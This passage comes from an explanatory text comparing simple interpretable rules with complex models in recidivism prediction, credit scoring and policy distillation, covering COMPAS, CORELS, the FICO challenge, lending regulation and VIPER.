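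The certificate applies to the training data, the chosen penalty and lists built from conditions the program enumerated in advance. It doesn't guarantee anything about new defendants, so Angelino and colleagues also ran a ten-fold test, repeatedly fitting a list to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. Average accuracy was 0.665, compared with 0.660 for COMPAS. With roughly 7,000 defendants, each figure has a standard error of about 0.006, so the difference is within sampling error. Random forests did no better on the same data.

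Because the list is short, its oddities are easy to find. A 19-year-old woman with two prior offenses gets a "no", while a 22-year-old woman with the same record gets a "yes", although the risk of reoffending generally falls with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker wrote in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), part of a later exchange with Northpointe, that they did not recommend using this list. They valued it because people could see what it computed and criticize it.

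### Points for bail decisions

CORELS needs specialized software, but anyone who knows basic statistics can carry out select-regress-and-round, the method that Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*. The analyst selects a few features, fits a logistic regression to them, rescales the coefficients so that the largest has a chosen size, such as 10, and rounds each to the nearest whole number.

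Their main example concerns failure to appear in court, which is a different outcome from reoffending but matters in the same bail hearings. The data covered 165,000 nonviolent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office had charged between 2010 and 2015. Jung and colleagues chose age and past failures to appear as the two features and arrived at these points:

| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
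|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

One possible policy is to release everyone with a total below 10.5. A 22-year-old who has missed court once has 12 points and would have to post bail, while a 40-year-old with the same history has 8 and would go free. Nobody over 50 can reach 10.5, whatever their history, and a judge might well want to reconsider that.

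Jung and colleagues estimated that this policy would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who fail to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 features produced nearly the same trade-off between releases and missed appearances at every threshold. Nobody can observe how a defendant would have behaved under a decision the judge didn't make, so Jung and colleagues estimated those outcomes with a statistical model. To test the estimates, they supposed that judges saw an unrecorded trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of a missed appearance. The estimates typically changed by only half a percentage point.

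The result carried over less well to other problems. On 22 public datasets, rules with at most five features and weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUC of 0.87. That was about as good as logistic regression with all the features, but random forests averaged 0.92. Some of these datasets, such as those on chess endgames, contain hardly any noise, so one would expect a larger gap.

The paper also offers a formula for the cost of simplifying. It treats the simple rule's score as the full model's score plus random error:

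AUC of the rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the full model's scores among people with the same outcome. If γ = 0.2, an AUC of 0.70, which is typical of recidivism scores, falls to 0.684. Even if the error varies as much as the scores (γ = 1), it falls only to 0.645, while an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.818. Crude scoring therefore lowers AUC less, in absolute terms, when the full model is less accurate. Real simplification errors aren't random, though, because a rule that leaves out an important feature makes the same mistake about everyone who has it.

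### The vendor and the criminologists respond

Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had misdescribed its product. It wrote that most of the 137 items help staff decide what services a person needs and that "the COMPAS risk assessment has six inputs only", but it didn't list the six. Dressel and Farid replied that two features predicted as well as COMPAS, however many inputs COMPAS used. Their reply was in an email quoted in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

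Both counts, 137 and six, can be defended, depending on what one calls an input. Northpointe's practitioner guide gives a formula for the violence score with five terms: the person's current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales for history of violence, education and work, and failure to comply with court orders or supervision. Rudin and colleagues count as many as 26 questionnaire items in those subscales. So 137 is much too high for this score, but "six inputs" understates how many facts about a person the software needs.

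The study attracted attention because a model with two features had matched a score thought to use 137. If the score is actually a weighted sum of about six quantities, one small formula matched another, and the result is weaker evidence about complex models than the headlines implied.

equivant also suspected overfitting, on the grounds that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their two-feature rule on the same data. Overfitting is unlikely to explain much when a model has three parameters and thousands of cases. A later replication by Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, settled the matter for a slightly larger regression by fitting it to 6,214 of the Broward defendants and testing it on the other 1,000. It was right 68% of the time.

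The company had a stronger case when it asked for a test on outside data. Dressel and Farid fitted their rule to Broward defendants, as did the CORELS team, whereas COMPAS is a general product that Northpointe adjusts to the local population only when it converts raw scores to the 1–10 scale. The simple rules therefore had an advantage on Broward data. The advantage could be large, since Wang and colleagues found that models fitted in Florida or Kentucky tended to do worse in the other state.

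Criminologists objected more to the comparison with lay people. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who had no ties to Northpointe, argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (*Federal Probation*, 2018) that the experiment had "loaded the deck". Participants saw only facts known to predict reoffending, without the victim statements, family details and other distractions in a real file. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Even so, the average participant did slightly but significantly worse than COMPAS, and only the pooled judgments matched it.

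These are good objections to the claim that untrained people are as accurate as COMPAS in real conditions. They barely apply to the two-feature rule, which isn't affected by distraction and needs no feedback once fitted. Holsinger and colleagues criticize such rules because they rely on age and past convictions, which can't be changed. A probation officer therefore can't use the score to decide whether to arrange drug treatment or job training, or to judge whether it has helped.

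### What accuracy hides

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four datasets. Under the original conditions, they got almost the original result: 64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS, and 68% for their own logistic regression, which used the same facts the participants saw.

They then tried to predict violent crime in the same county. Only 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent offense, and COMPAS and the regression both scored 89%, the same as a rule that uses no inputs and always answers "no". Participants scored 83% with feedback and 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even after being told how rare violent reoffending was.

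The other two datasets came from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a commercial tool that records employment, education, substance use and other matters missing from the ProPublica files. Lin and colleagues compared a model that used only basic facts, such as age, sex and past offenses, with one that also used the ten LSI-R risk factors. Adding the risk factors hardly changed accuracy, but it did improve the ranking of people by risk, as measured by AUC.

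Accuracy can miss differences between models here because few people in these datasets had a predicted risk above 50%. If new information moves one person from 10% to 3% and another from 10% to 35%, the yes-or-no prediction for both is still "no", so accuracy doesn't change. But the difference matters to an agency with room for only some people in a supervision program. Among 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom returned to prison, the half that the richer model ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who went back, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 58% for human participants who saw the same information but got no feedback.

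A rule based on age and priors can thus match a better-informed model in accuracy and still be worse at ranking people. In this case the improvement came from more information about each person. It didn't require a black box, since the better model was a logistic regression.

### Reconstructing COMPAS

None of these comparisons examined how COMPAS arrives at its scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out part of the formula from the Broward data. Northpointe's guide describes the violence score as

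raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × noncompliance

The weights in the scoring formula are secret. Other researchers had tried to infer them by fitting a model that predicts the scores from the available facts, but the ProPublica files contain none of the answers about education and work. If those answers vary with age, some of their effect will appear in the fitted model as an effect of age, and the inferred formula will be wrong.

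Rudin and colleagues instead looked at the people with the lowest score at each age. Someone arrested for the first time, with no criminal history and the lowest value on every subscale, should have the lowest possible score for their age. Their current age and age at first arrest are equal, so the formula reduces to −(w₁ + w₂) × age. The lower edge of a graph of raw scores against age should therefore be a straight line.

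Rudin and colleagues' best reconstruction of the general score falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. This supports a nonlinear dependence on age, contrary to the guide, but it assumes that at most ages some people have the lowest value on every subscale. The researchers could check that only for the subscales they had data on, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can confirm the reconstruction.

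In their 2020 rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues quote Northpointe's reply that they had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical one, and that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. They pointed out that the informal description was an equation. They also report that Northpointe indicated that COMPAS is logistic regression with a small number of transformed features. If so, COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. It might well qualify as an explicit rule if Northpointe published it with its weights, although it would be longer than the CORELS list.

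The Broward studies show that short rules match the accuracy of COMPAS on one county's records. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the two-year files mistakenly include too many reoffenders. This makes the reoffending rate unreliable, but is less of a problem for comparing methods on the same cases.

Similar accuracy does not establish fidelity, because equally accurate classifiers at this level can disagree on most cases. There is direct evidence that CORELS and COMPAS disagree on some. Rudin and colleagues identified many defendants with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, whereas the CORELS list predicts reoffending for everyone with more than three prior offenses. Some of the low scores may come from data errors, but this is hard to determine because the COMPAS formula is secret.

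Nobody has shown that COMPAS computes the two-feature regression or the CORELS list. Its documentation suggests that it doesn't, because COMPAS includes subscales for education and work, which neither rule contains. Similar error rates by race don't establish that two models work the same way. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, but this doesn't show that COMPAS uses only age.

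### Later comparisons

The general claim that complex models add little to recidivism prediction has held up better than any conclusion about COMPAS itself. Wang and colleagues tested it on twelve prediction problems, six types of crime each over six months and two years, using data from Broward County and Kentucky. They compared predicted probabilities instead of only yes-or-no answers, which avoids much of the difficulty that Lin and colleagues had identified. Black-box models were not significantly better than interpretable ones on any of the twelve problems. Several interpretable models also beat COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, a published points system used in pretrial hearings. Some of these models fit in a one-page table, while others, such as explainable boosting machines, need a set of graphs.

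A systematic review, *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022), likewise found that logistic regression and random forests performed about equally well. The typical AUC in the studies it covered was 0.74. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses recidivism as a standard example of a problem so random that simpler models tend to do as well as complex ones.

Legal scholars have been slower to recognize that simple rules come close to commercial recidivism scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that people generally presume machine-learning methods to be better than simple linear models because their designers aim for accuracy on new cases. It adds that the opacity of machine-learning methods may help explain why so few courts have adopted them. Judging by the recidivism evidence, courts that kept simpler tools have probably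 lost little accuracy.

The most recent test, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), examines a machine-learning system that has assessed prisoners for more than 15 years. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of thousands of releases and trained interpretable models on it. These models predicted reoffending better than the existing system, and their error rates differed less between groups. Singh and Castillo also required that progress in rehabilitation lower a person's score, which partly answers the complaint that simple rules depend on facts nobody can change.

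Singh and Castillo then checked how often similarly accurate models disagreed about the same prisoner. Agreement could be substantially higher than the worst-case guarantees, but some prisoners' predictions still depended on which model the authorities happened to choose. For these prisoners, they propose giving each the lowest risk that any of the comparable models assigns.

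## How close do simple rules come to complex models in credit scoring?

Lenders, like courts, must predict from a file whether someone will fail to meet an obligation over the next year or two. Job losses and illnesses cause many defaults, and the file rarely gives warning of them, so credit scoring is also noisy. But lenders have records on far more people than courts do, which helps complex models, and the law entitles rejected applicants to an explanation, which favors simple ones.

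### Scorecards

Lenders use points systems like the scorecards for heart failure and bail. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) traces statistical credit scoring back to 1941. By the 1990s most lenders had adopted logistic regression, and it is still the standard method in regulated consumer lending.

To build a scorecard, an analyst first cuts each feature into bands and measures how good or bad each band is:

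weight of evidence = ln( (g / G) / (b / B) )

g and b are the numbers of borrowers in the band who repaid and defaulted, and G and B are the totals for the whole dataset. Suppose a lender has had 10,000 borrowers, of whom 9,000 repaid and 1,000 defaulted. Of the 2,000 with a recent missed payment, 1,500 repaid and 500 defaulted. Their weight of evidence is ln((1,500 / 9,000) / (500 / 1,000)) = ln(1/3), or about −1.10. For the other 8,000, it is ln((7,500 / 9,000) / (500 / 1,000)), or about 0.51.

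These numbers are changes in the logarithm of the odds. The odds of repayment are 9 to 1 overall, 3 to 1 after a missed payment and 15 to 1 otherwise. A logistic regression then gives each feature a coefficient to correct for overlap between features, and the lender rescales the results into points. If 20 points are meant to double the odds and the coefficient is 1, a borrower with a missed payment scores about 46 points lower than one without, because their odds differ by a factor of five, or about 2.3 doublings.

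Each coefficient belongs to one risk factor, so an auditor can check the coefficients one at a time. Regulators also came to accept scorecards built this way.

Lenders also want a scorecard to be monotonic, meaning that a worse record never improves the score. A flexible model can easily break this rule if, for instance, the few people with very long credit histories happened to default.

However, scorecards are not always public. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose score dominates American consumer lending, publishes the weights of five broad categories: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. It keeps the calculation secret, so the score is as much a black box to applicants as COMPAS is to defendants.

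### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO invited researchers to predict loan defaults and explain their predictions. It released about 10,000 applications for home-equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their property as needed. Each application came with 23 features from anonymized credit-bureau data. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind at any point in the first 24 months.

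Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe the entry from Rudin's team at Duke University in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. They report that the entrants had to explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions. FICO also specified which features had to be monotonic.

About half of the borrowers fell behind, far more than in an ordinary loan portfolio. The Duke team assumed that someone had already screened the data for people at risk of default. Results from this group may therefore not carry over to ordinary applicants, many of whom are easier to classify.

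Most entrants built a black-box model and then explained it. Teams from Duke and IBM instead submitted models that people could read directly, and both teams won prizes.

### Duke's two-layer model

The fullest account of the Duke model is Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history, with one to four features in each. Every group has its own small scorecard, called a subscale, which estimates the risk of default from those features alone:

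r_k = σ( b_k + Σ f_p(x_p) )

The sum runs over the features in group k. Each f_p is a step function that converts the value of feature p into points, b_k is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability. A second formula combines the ten probabilities:

r = σ( b + Σ α_k r_k )

The weights α_k can't be negative, so a higher risk on any subscale never lowers the final risk.

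The step functions use a similar trick to stay monotonic. One feature is the "external risk estimate", for which higher values mean lower risk. Instead of fitting points for separate bands, the team fitted them for overlapping conditions:

| Condition | Points if true |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 0.782 |
| Below 71 | 0.748 |
| Below 76 | 0.595 |
| Below 81 | 0.768 |
| Value not missing | −1.094 |

A person with a value of 33 meets all five conditions and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points. Someone with 73 meets only the last three and gets 0.269. The team required the points for the first four conditions to be zero or more, so falling below any of their thresholds can only add risk.

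This feature is the only one in its subscale. The subscale converts 1.799 points into a default risk of 81.9%, which implies a constant of about −0.29. With that constant, a value of 85, which scores −1.094 points, gives a risk of about 20%.

However, the external risk estimate limits the Duke model's transparency. Chen and colleagues describe this input, one of 23, as a consolidated version of other risk markers, which means it is itself a risk score. A reader can see exactly how the model uses the score but not how the score's supplier calculated it.

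### What the feature preparation contributed

The Duke team compared its model with many others by ten-fold cross-validation. It trained the other models twice, once on the raw features and once on the same yes/no conditions that its own model used. The table gives the AUC for some of the models.

| Model | Raw features | Prepared features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (Duke) | – | 0.806 |
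| Single-layer additive model | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

On the prepared features, most of the models are practically tied. The Duke model's AUC is 0.006 higher than XGBoost's, but each model's AUC varied by more than 0.02 between test folds. Preparing the features made a much bigger difference, raising the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030 and that of the neural network by 0.050, more than enough to change the ranking. Someone who compared the Duke model only with XGBoost on raw features would have seen a lead of 0.024 and might have concluded that simplicity improves prediction.

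Part of the benefit probably came from the treatment of missing values. FICO coded them as −7, −8 or −9, depending on the reason. If a linear model treats these codes as ordinary numbers, a person with no credit-bureau record appears to have an extremely low external risk estimate. The Duke team instead gave each code its own points.

It is less clear why preparing the data helped XGBoost, since it learns its own thresholds. Georgantas and Richiardi's tuned XGBoost model reached 0.801 on home-equity data, so the 0.782 may partly reflect weaker settings. If so, good preparation is useful for XGBoost but essential only for the simple models.

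The second layer hardly matters for prediction. The single-layer version, one large scorecard with monotonic steps, scored 0.805. The subscales are there to help people read the model, since a loan officer can look at ten separate risks before going into the details.

These results show that the models are about equally accurate. The Duke model was right 73.8% of the time and XGBoost 73.2%. With those accuracies, they could in principle still disagree about as many as 53% of applicants.

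### IBM's two rules

IBM's entry was much shorter. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two rules with three conditions each. An applicant who meets all three conditions of either rule gets one prediction, and everyone else gets the other. IBM reports an accuracy of 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

This entry took first place in the organizers' evaluation. Data scientists who knew the field read each entry's explanations and had to work out what the model would predict, without seeing its predictions. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. According to Chen and colleagues, each judge got only four cases and could not use the interactive displays that some teams had built. Two short rules suit such a test well. The judges also had no way to check fidelity, so an explanation that misrepresented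 its model could still have scored well.

FICO ran a second evaluation of its own and ranked the Duke entry first, though the Duke team never learned the criteria.

In the Duke team's comparison, IBM's method had an accuracy of 71.1% but an AUC of only 0.621, far below that of every other model they tested. A yes/no rule can do well on accuracy and badly on AUC because AUC measures how well a model ranks people, and the rule only sorts them into two groups without ranking anyone within a group.

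Suppose a rule is right about 71% of the people who default and 71% of those who repay. If we pick one person of each kind at random, the rule ranks them correctly when it is right about both, which happens for 0.71 × 0.71, or 50.4%, of pairs. It ranks them the wrong way round when it is wrong about both, as it is for 8.4% of pairs. The remaining 41.2% are ties, which conventionally count as half, so the AUC is 0.504 + 0.206 = 0.71.

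If the Duke model also gave only yes or no answers, its AUC would be about 0.74, in line with its accuracy. Its actual AUC is 0.806 because it ranks people within the yes and no groups. That ranking accounts for about 0.07 of its 0.095 AUC advantage over a 71% accurate rule, and making fewer mistakes accounts for less than 0.03.

The same arithmetic suggests that 0.621 is too low for IBM's rules. A yes/no rule has an AUC close to its accuracy when the two outcomes are about equally common, as they are in the FICO data. The comparison may have treated ties differently. A fairer figure is probably about 0.71, which is still well below 0.80.

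If a default costs a lender ten times what it earns on a repaid loan, it should lend only to people whose risk of default is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A rule trained for accuracy effectively sets the cutoff near 50%, and without a ranking, the lender can't change that cutoff except by training a new rule. It also can't set interest rates by risk, beyond charging one rate to each of the rule's two groups.

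Chen and colleagues also object that IBM's rules ignore delinquency and the age of a person's accounts, which they say applicants would not accept. They may be right about applicants, but leaving those features out lowered accuracy by only two or three points.

### Pretrained models for tables

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* provides the broadest current evidence, comparing 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. The datasets contain from 1,000 to 532,428 loans, with default rates between 6.7% and 40%.

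The leading methods were neural networks pretrained on many artificial tables. A lender gives such a network its past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applications. The network predicts the outcomes of the new applications in one pass, without changing its parameters. It is unusually hard to interpret because an applicant's score depends on the entire table of past loans as well as on the network.

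With all the data, TabPFN-3, the best of these networks, had an average AUC of 0.764, and CatBoost, the best conventional method, had 0.750. Logistic regression averaged 0.715 and trailed TabPFN-3 on all 14 datasets. This gap of about 0.05 is consistent with a well-known 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers. According to Kanziga and colleagues, the best combined models in that benchmark beat logistic regression by 0.03 to 0.05.

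Not every complex method did well, however. XGBoost averaged 0.725, only 0.01 above logistic regression.

Two further experiments varied the number of loans and the share that defaulted. The table shows the average AUCs.

| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loans (14 datasets) | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| 750 loans (9 datasets) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% default rate (6 datasets) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
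| 0.25% default rate (6 datasets) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With 750 loans, logistic regression performs about as well as CatBoost. In a separate experiment, it is slightly ahead when only one loan in 400 defaults. At that rate, the smallest dataset in the experiment contains only about 59 defaults, too few for CatBoost to learn complicated patterns. CatBoost also ran without tuning, which might have helped. TabPFN-3 holds up better because it uses patterns learned in pretraining, but its lead over logistic regression still falls from 0.067 to 0.029 as defaults become rare.

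Logistic regression was also the best of the main methods at predicting the overall default rate. TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, which would mean 1,420 unexpected defaults in a portfolio of 100,000 loans. CatBoost overestimated it by 1.27 points on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.08.

This advantage follows from how logistic regression works. The usual fitting procedure chooses the constant so that

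Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

where yᵢ is 1 if loan i defaulted and 0 if it didn't, and pᵢ is the predicted probability. The average prediction therefore equals the default rate in the training data, and it will be close on new loans if they come from the same population. TabPFN-3 has no such constraint.

The bias would matter if a bank used the raw predictions to decide how much money to set aside for losses. It matters less for approving loans, which depends mostly on ranking applicants by risk. Banks also commonly adjust the average prediction in a separate step.

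Simple models did worse at predicting how much a lender loses once a borrower has defaulted. On average across seven datasets, linear regression explained 34% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%. Losses tend to cluster near zero and near the full amount, which a straight line fits badly.

### Would a proper scorecard have done better?

The benchmark probably understates what a good scorecard can do. Its logistic regression received standardized numbers and yes/no variables for categories, and the paper describes no scorecard-style bands. On the FICO data, similar banding improved performance by 0.03, equal to most of the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost in the benchmark. The benchmark also included no additive models with curves or steps. In TabArena's two lending tasks, such a model closed about nine tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best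 complex one.

But bands don't always close the gap. Kanziga and colleagues describe a weight-of-evidence scorecard that reached about 0.72 on Taiwanese credit-card data, compared with about 0.78 for XGBoost. We would need to test carefully built scorecards on all 14 datasets to know how much of the 0.05 deficit against TabPFN-3 comes from using a simple model.

Kanziga and colleagues propose keeping the scorecard and adding a correction:

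p = p_scorecard + α × correction

A boosting model trained on the scorecard's errors predicts the correction, and α is larger when the scorecard is less certain. On the Taiwanese data, the combination did as well as XGBoost alone (0.776 against 0.775).

To show how far a reader can rely on the scorecard part, they calculate its share of each prediction by dividing the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the weighted correction. They call a prediction fully interpretable if the share is at least 0.9. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese cases qualified, so recovering most of the accuracy meant losing most of the transparency.

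A second test used survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to predict whether people had a bank account, which stood in for a lender's decision about whom to serve. Rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to fall in the least interpretable group, where the scorecard's share is below 0.7. People with primary education or less were 32 points more likely to fall in that group than those with more schooling.

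At least part of this is an artifact of the measure. If the scorecard gives a probability of 0.60 and the correction is 0.05, the scorecard's share is 0.60 / 0.65, or 92%. If the probability is 0.10 and the correction is the same, the share is 67%. Predictions for groups that are less likely to have an account will therefore look less interpretable, even if the corrections are equally large. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest calculating the ratio on a logarithmic scale.

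### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Mondaq's *CFPB says creditors must provide reasons for taking adverse action* explains that lenders cannot meet this requirement by citing internal standards or saying that the applicant's score was too low.

In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that this duty applies even when a lender uses a complex algorithm. The bureau withdrew the circular and many other documents on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). But the circular only restated what the Act and Regulation B already required, so its withdrawal did not remove the duty. In a second circular, CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not pick a reason from the standard checklist if it doesn't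 accurately describe why they refused.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued the CFPB in October 2026 for removing or narrowing three of Regulation B's protections. These appear to be the three areas the bureau proposed to cut back in November 2025: unintentional discrimination, discouragement of applicants and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons is not one of them.

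Some states go further. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A bank could do all of this without revealing how its model combines the data.

The choice of inputs raises a separate legal problem. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A short rule makes it easy to see whether a lender uses such records, but finding out whether they stand in for race or another protected trait takes data on the applicants.

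In the European Union, the main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to score them. The court added that giving people a complex formula would not be enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result might be.

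The EU's AI Act also classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and gives those affected a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

None of these laws requires a simple model. American law requires accurate reasons and European law requires an intelligible explanation, and a lender may try to provide either for a black-box model. In practice, though, the rules discourage complex models. Arya and colleagues write that lenders often avoid more accurate models because of explainability regulations, and that a major financial regulator approached IBM for help deciding how to update its own regulations.

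It is hard to make sure that the reasons given for a black box's predictions are true. The usual tools estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction after the model has been trained, and these estimates can change noticeably when the data change slightly. Even accurate reasons can be confusing when combined. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose credit report lists low credit use as a strength and having too few accounts as a weakness. The person can't tell from the report whether opening another account would help.

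With the Duke model, a lender can read the reasons for a prediction directly from the points. For one applicant with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, the two subscales that contributed most were delinquency and length of credit history. The team took the two largest items from each, which gave four reasons: a poor delinquency record in the past year, too many accounts with late payments, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. All four are true, but the fourth follows from the third, so the applicant gets only three distinct reasons.

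## How is a rule extracted from what a model does?

Most of the rules so far came from fitting outcomes such as arrests, defaults and aftershocks. Distillation instead fits a rule (the student) to the answers of a model (the teacher). The teacher's answers contain no noise, because a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input. The teacher can also label any number of inputs, including ones that never occurred in the data.

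Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed TREPAN in the mid-1990s, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a trained network's outputs. Few training cases reach the lower branches of a tree, so TREPAN generates more inputs that would reach them and has the network label those too.

### VIPER

Copying a controller, such as a network that plays a game or balances a pole, is harder because each action affects which situations come next. One small mistake can lead the student into a state the teacher never visits, where the student has no examples to copy.

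Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed an algorithm called VIPER for this problem. Its teacher is usually a neural network that has learned by trial and error to collect rewards, and its student is a decision tree. The procedure is:

1. Let the teacher play, and record each state together with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a sample from all the records so far, favoring states in which a mistake is costly.
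3. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.
4. Let the tree play. For each state it reaches, add the action the teacher would have taken to the records.
5. Return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

Step 4 comes from an older algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). VIPER's main addition is the weighting in step 2:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a

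V(s) is the teacher's expected total reward from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the player first takes action a and the teacher then takes over. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state.

Suppose that in a paddle game the tree sees only how far away the ball is, and may ask only one question. The records contain 100 states:

| Ball | States | Teacher's move | Reward after left | Reward after right | Weight | States × weight |
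|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 50 | Left | 10.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Halfway | 40 | Right | 9.8 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Close | 10 | Left | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 100 |

A tree with one question can divide the distances only once, so it can't choose left, then right, then left again as the distance changes, and it must get at least one row wrong. If every state counts equally, the best tree moves left when the ball is far and right otherwise. This tree agrees with the teacher in 90 states, but it loses 10 points for each of its ten mistakes.

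After weighting, close balls make up 100/113, or 88%, of the sample. The best tree then moves left when the ball is close and right otherwise. It is wrong in all 50 of the far states and so loses 5 points in total, instead of 100. It plays much better, even though its fidelity has dropped from 90% to 50%.

Bastani and colleagues construct an even more extreme case, in which a policy that differs from the teacher in a single state gets no reward, while another that differs almost everywhere gets nearly the full reward. They also prove a performance guarantee for a version of the method, but it does not cover decision trees, because the proof requires a convex problem and fitting a tree is not convex.

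The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final answers) to get a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. The trees took the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of the raw image. VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

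### What Bastani and colleagues proved about the trees

The aim of VIPER was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Decision trees suit this because each path through a tree is a short list of inequalities.

The most complete proof concerns a simplified Pong in which the player faces a wall. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests, and Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that it never misses the ball. They asked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because then the game can go on forever. The ball's motion and the tree are both made of linear pieces, so the question can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities. A program called Z3 then searched for a starting position from which the ball would not return in time.

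Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The team tried two repairs, adding a question at the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum.

The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the distillation had introduced the fault. The proof applies only to the repaired tree, and the network may have other faults that nobody has found.

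The other results are more limited:

- For a cart balancing a pole, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.
- Neither the network nor its tree was stable, in the sense of settling into the upright position. The team proved stability for a different tree, which they had distilled from a classical controller, and only for small deviations from upright.
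- For full Pong, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its move. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of those states with a comparable network, and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

### Searching for a program

A decision tree that controls a car needs many branches to approximate a smooth response, but a small program can express one directly. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) extracted such a program from a network that had learned to drive in a racing simulator.

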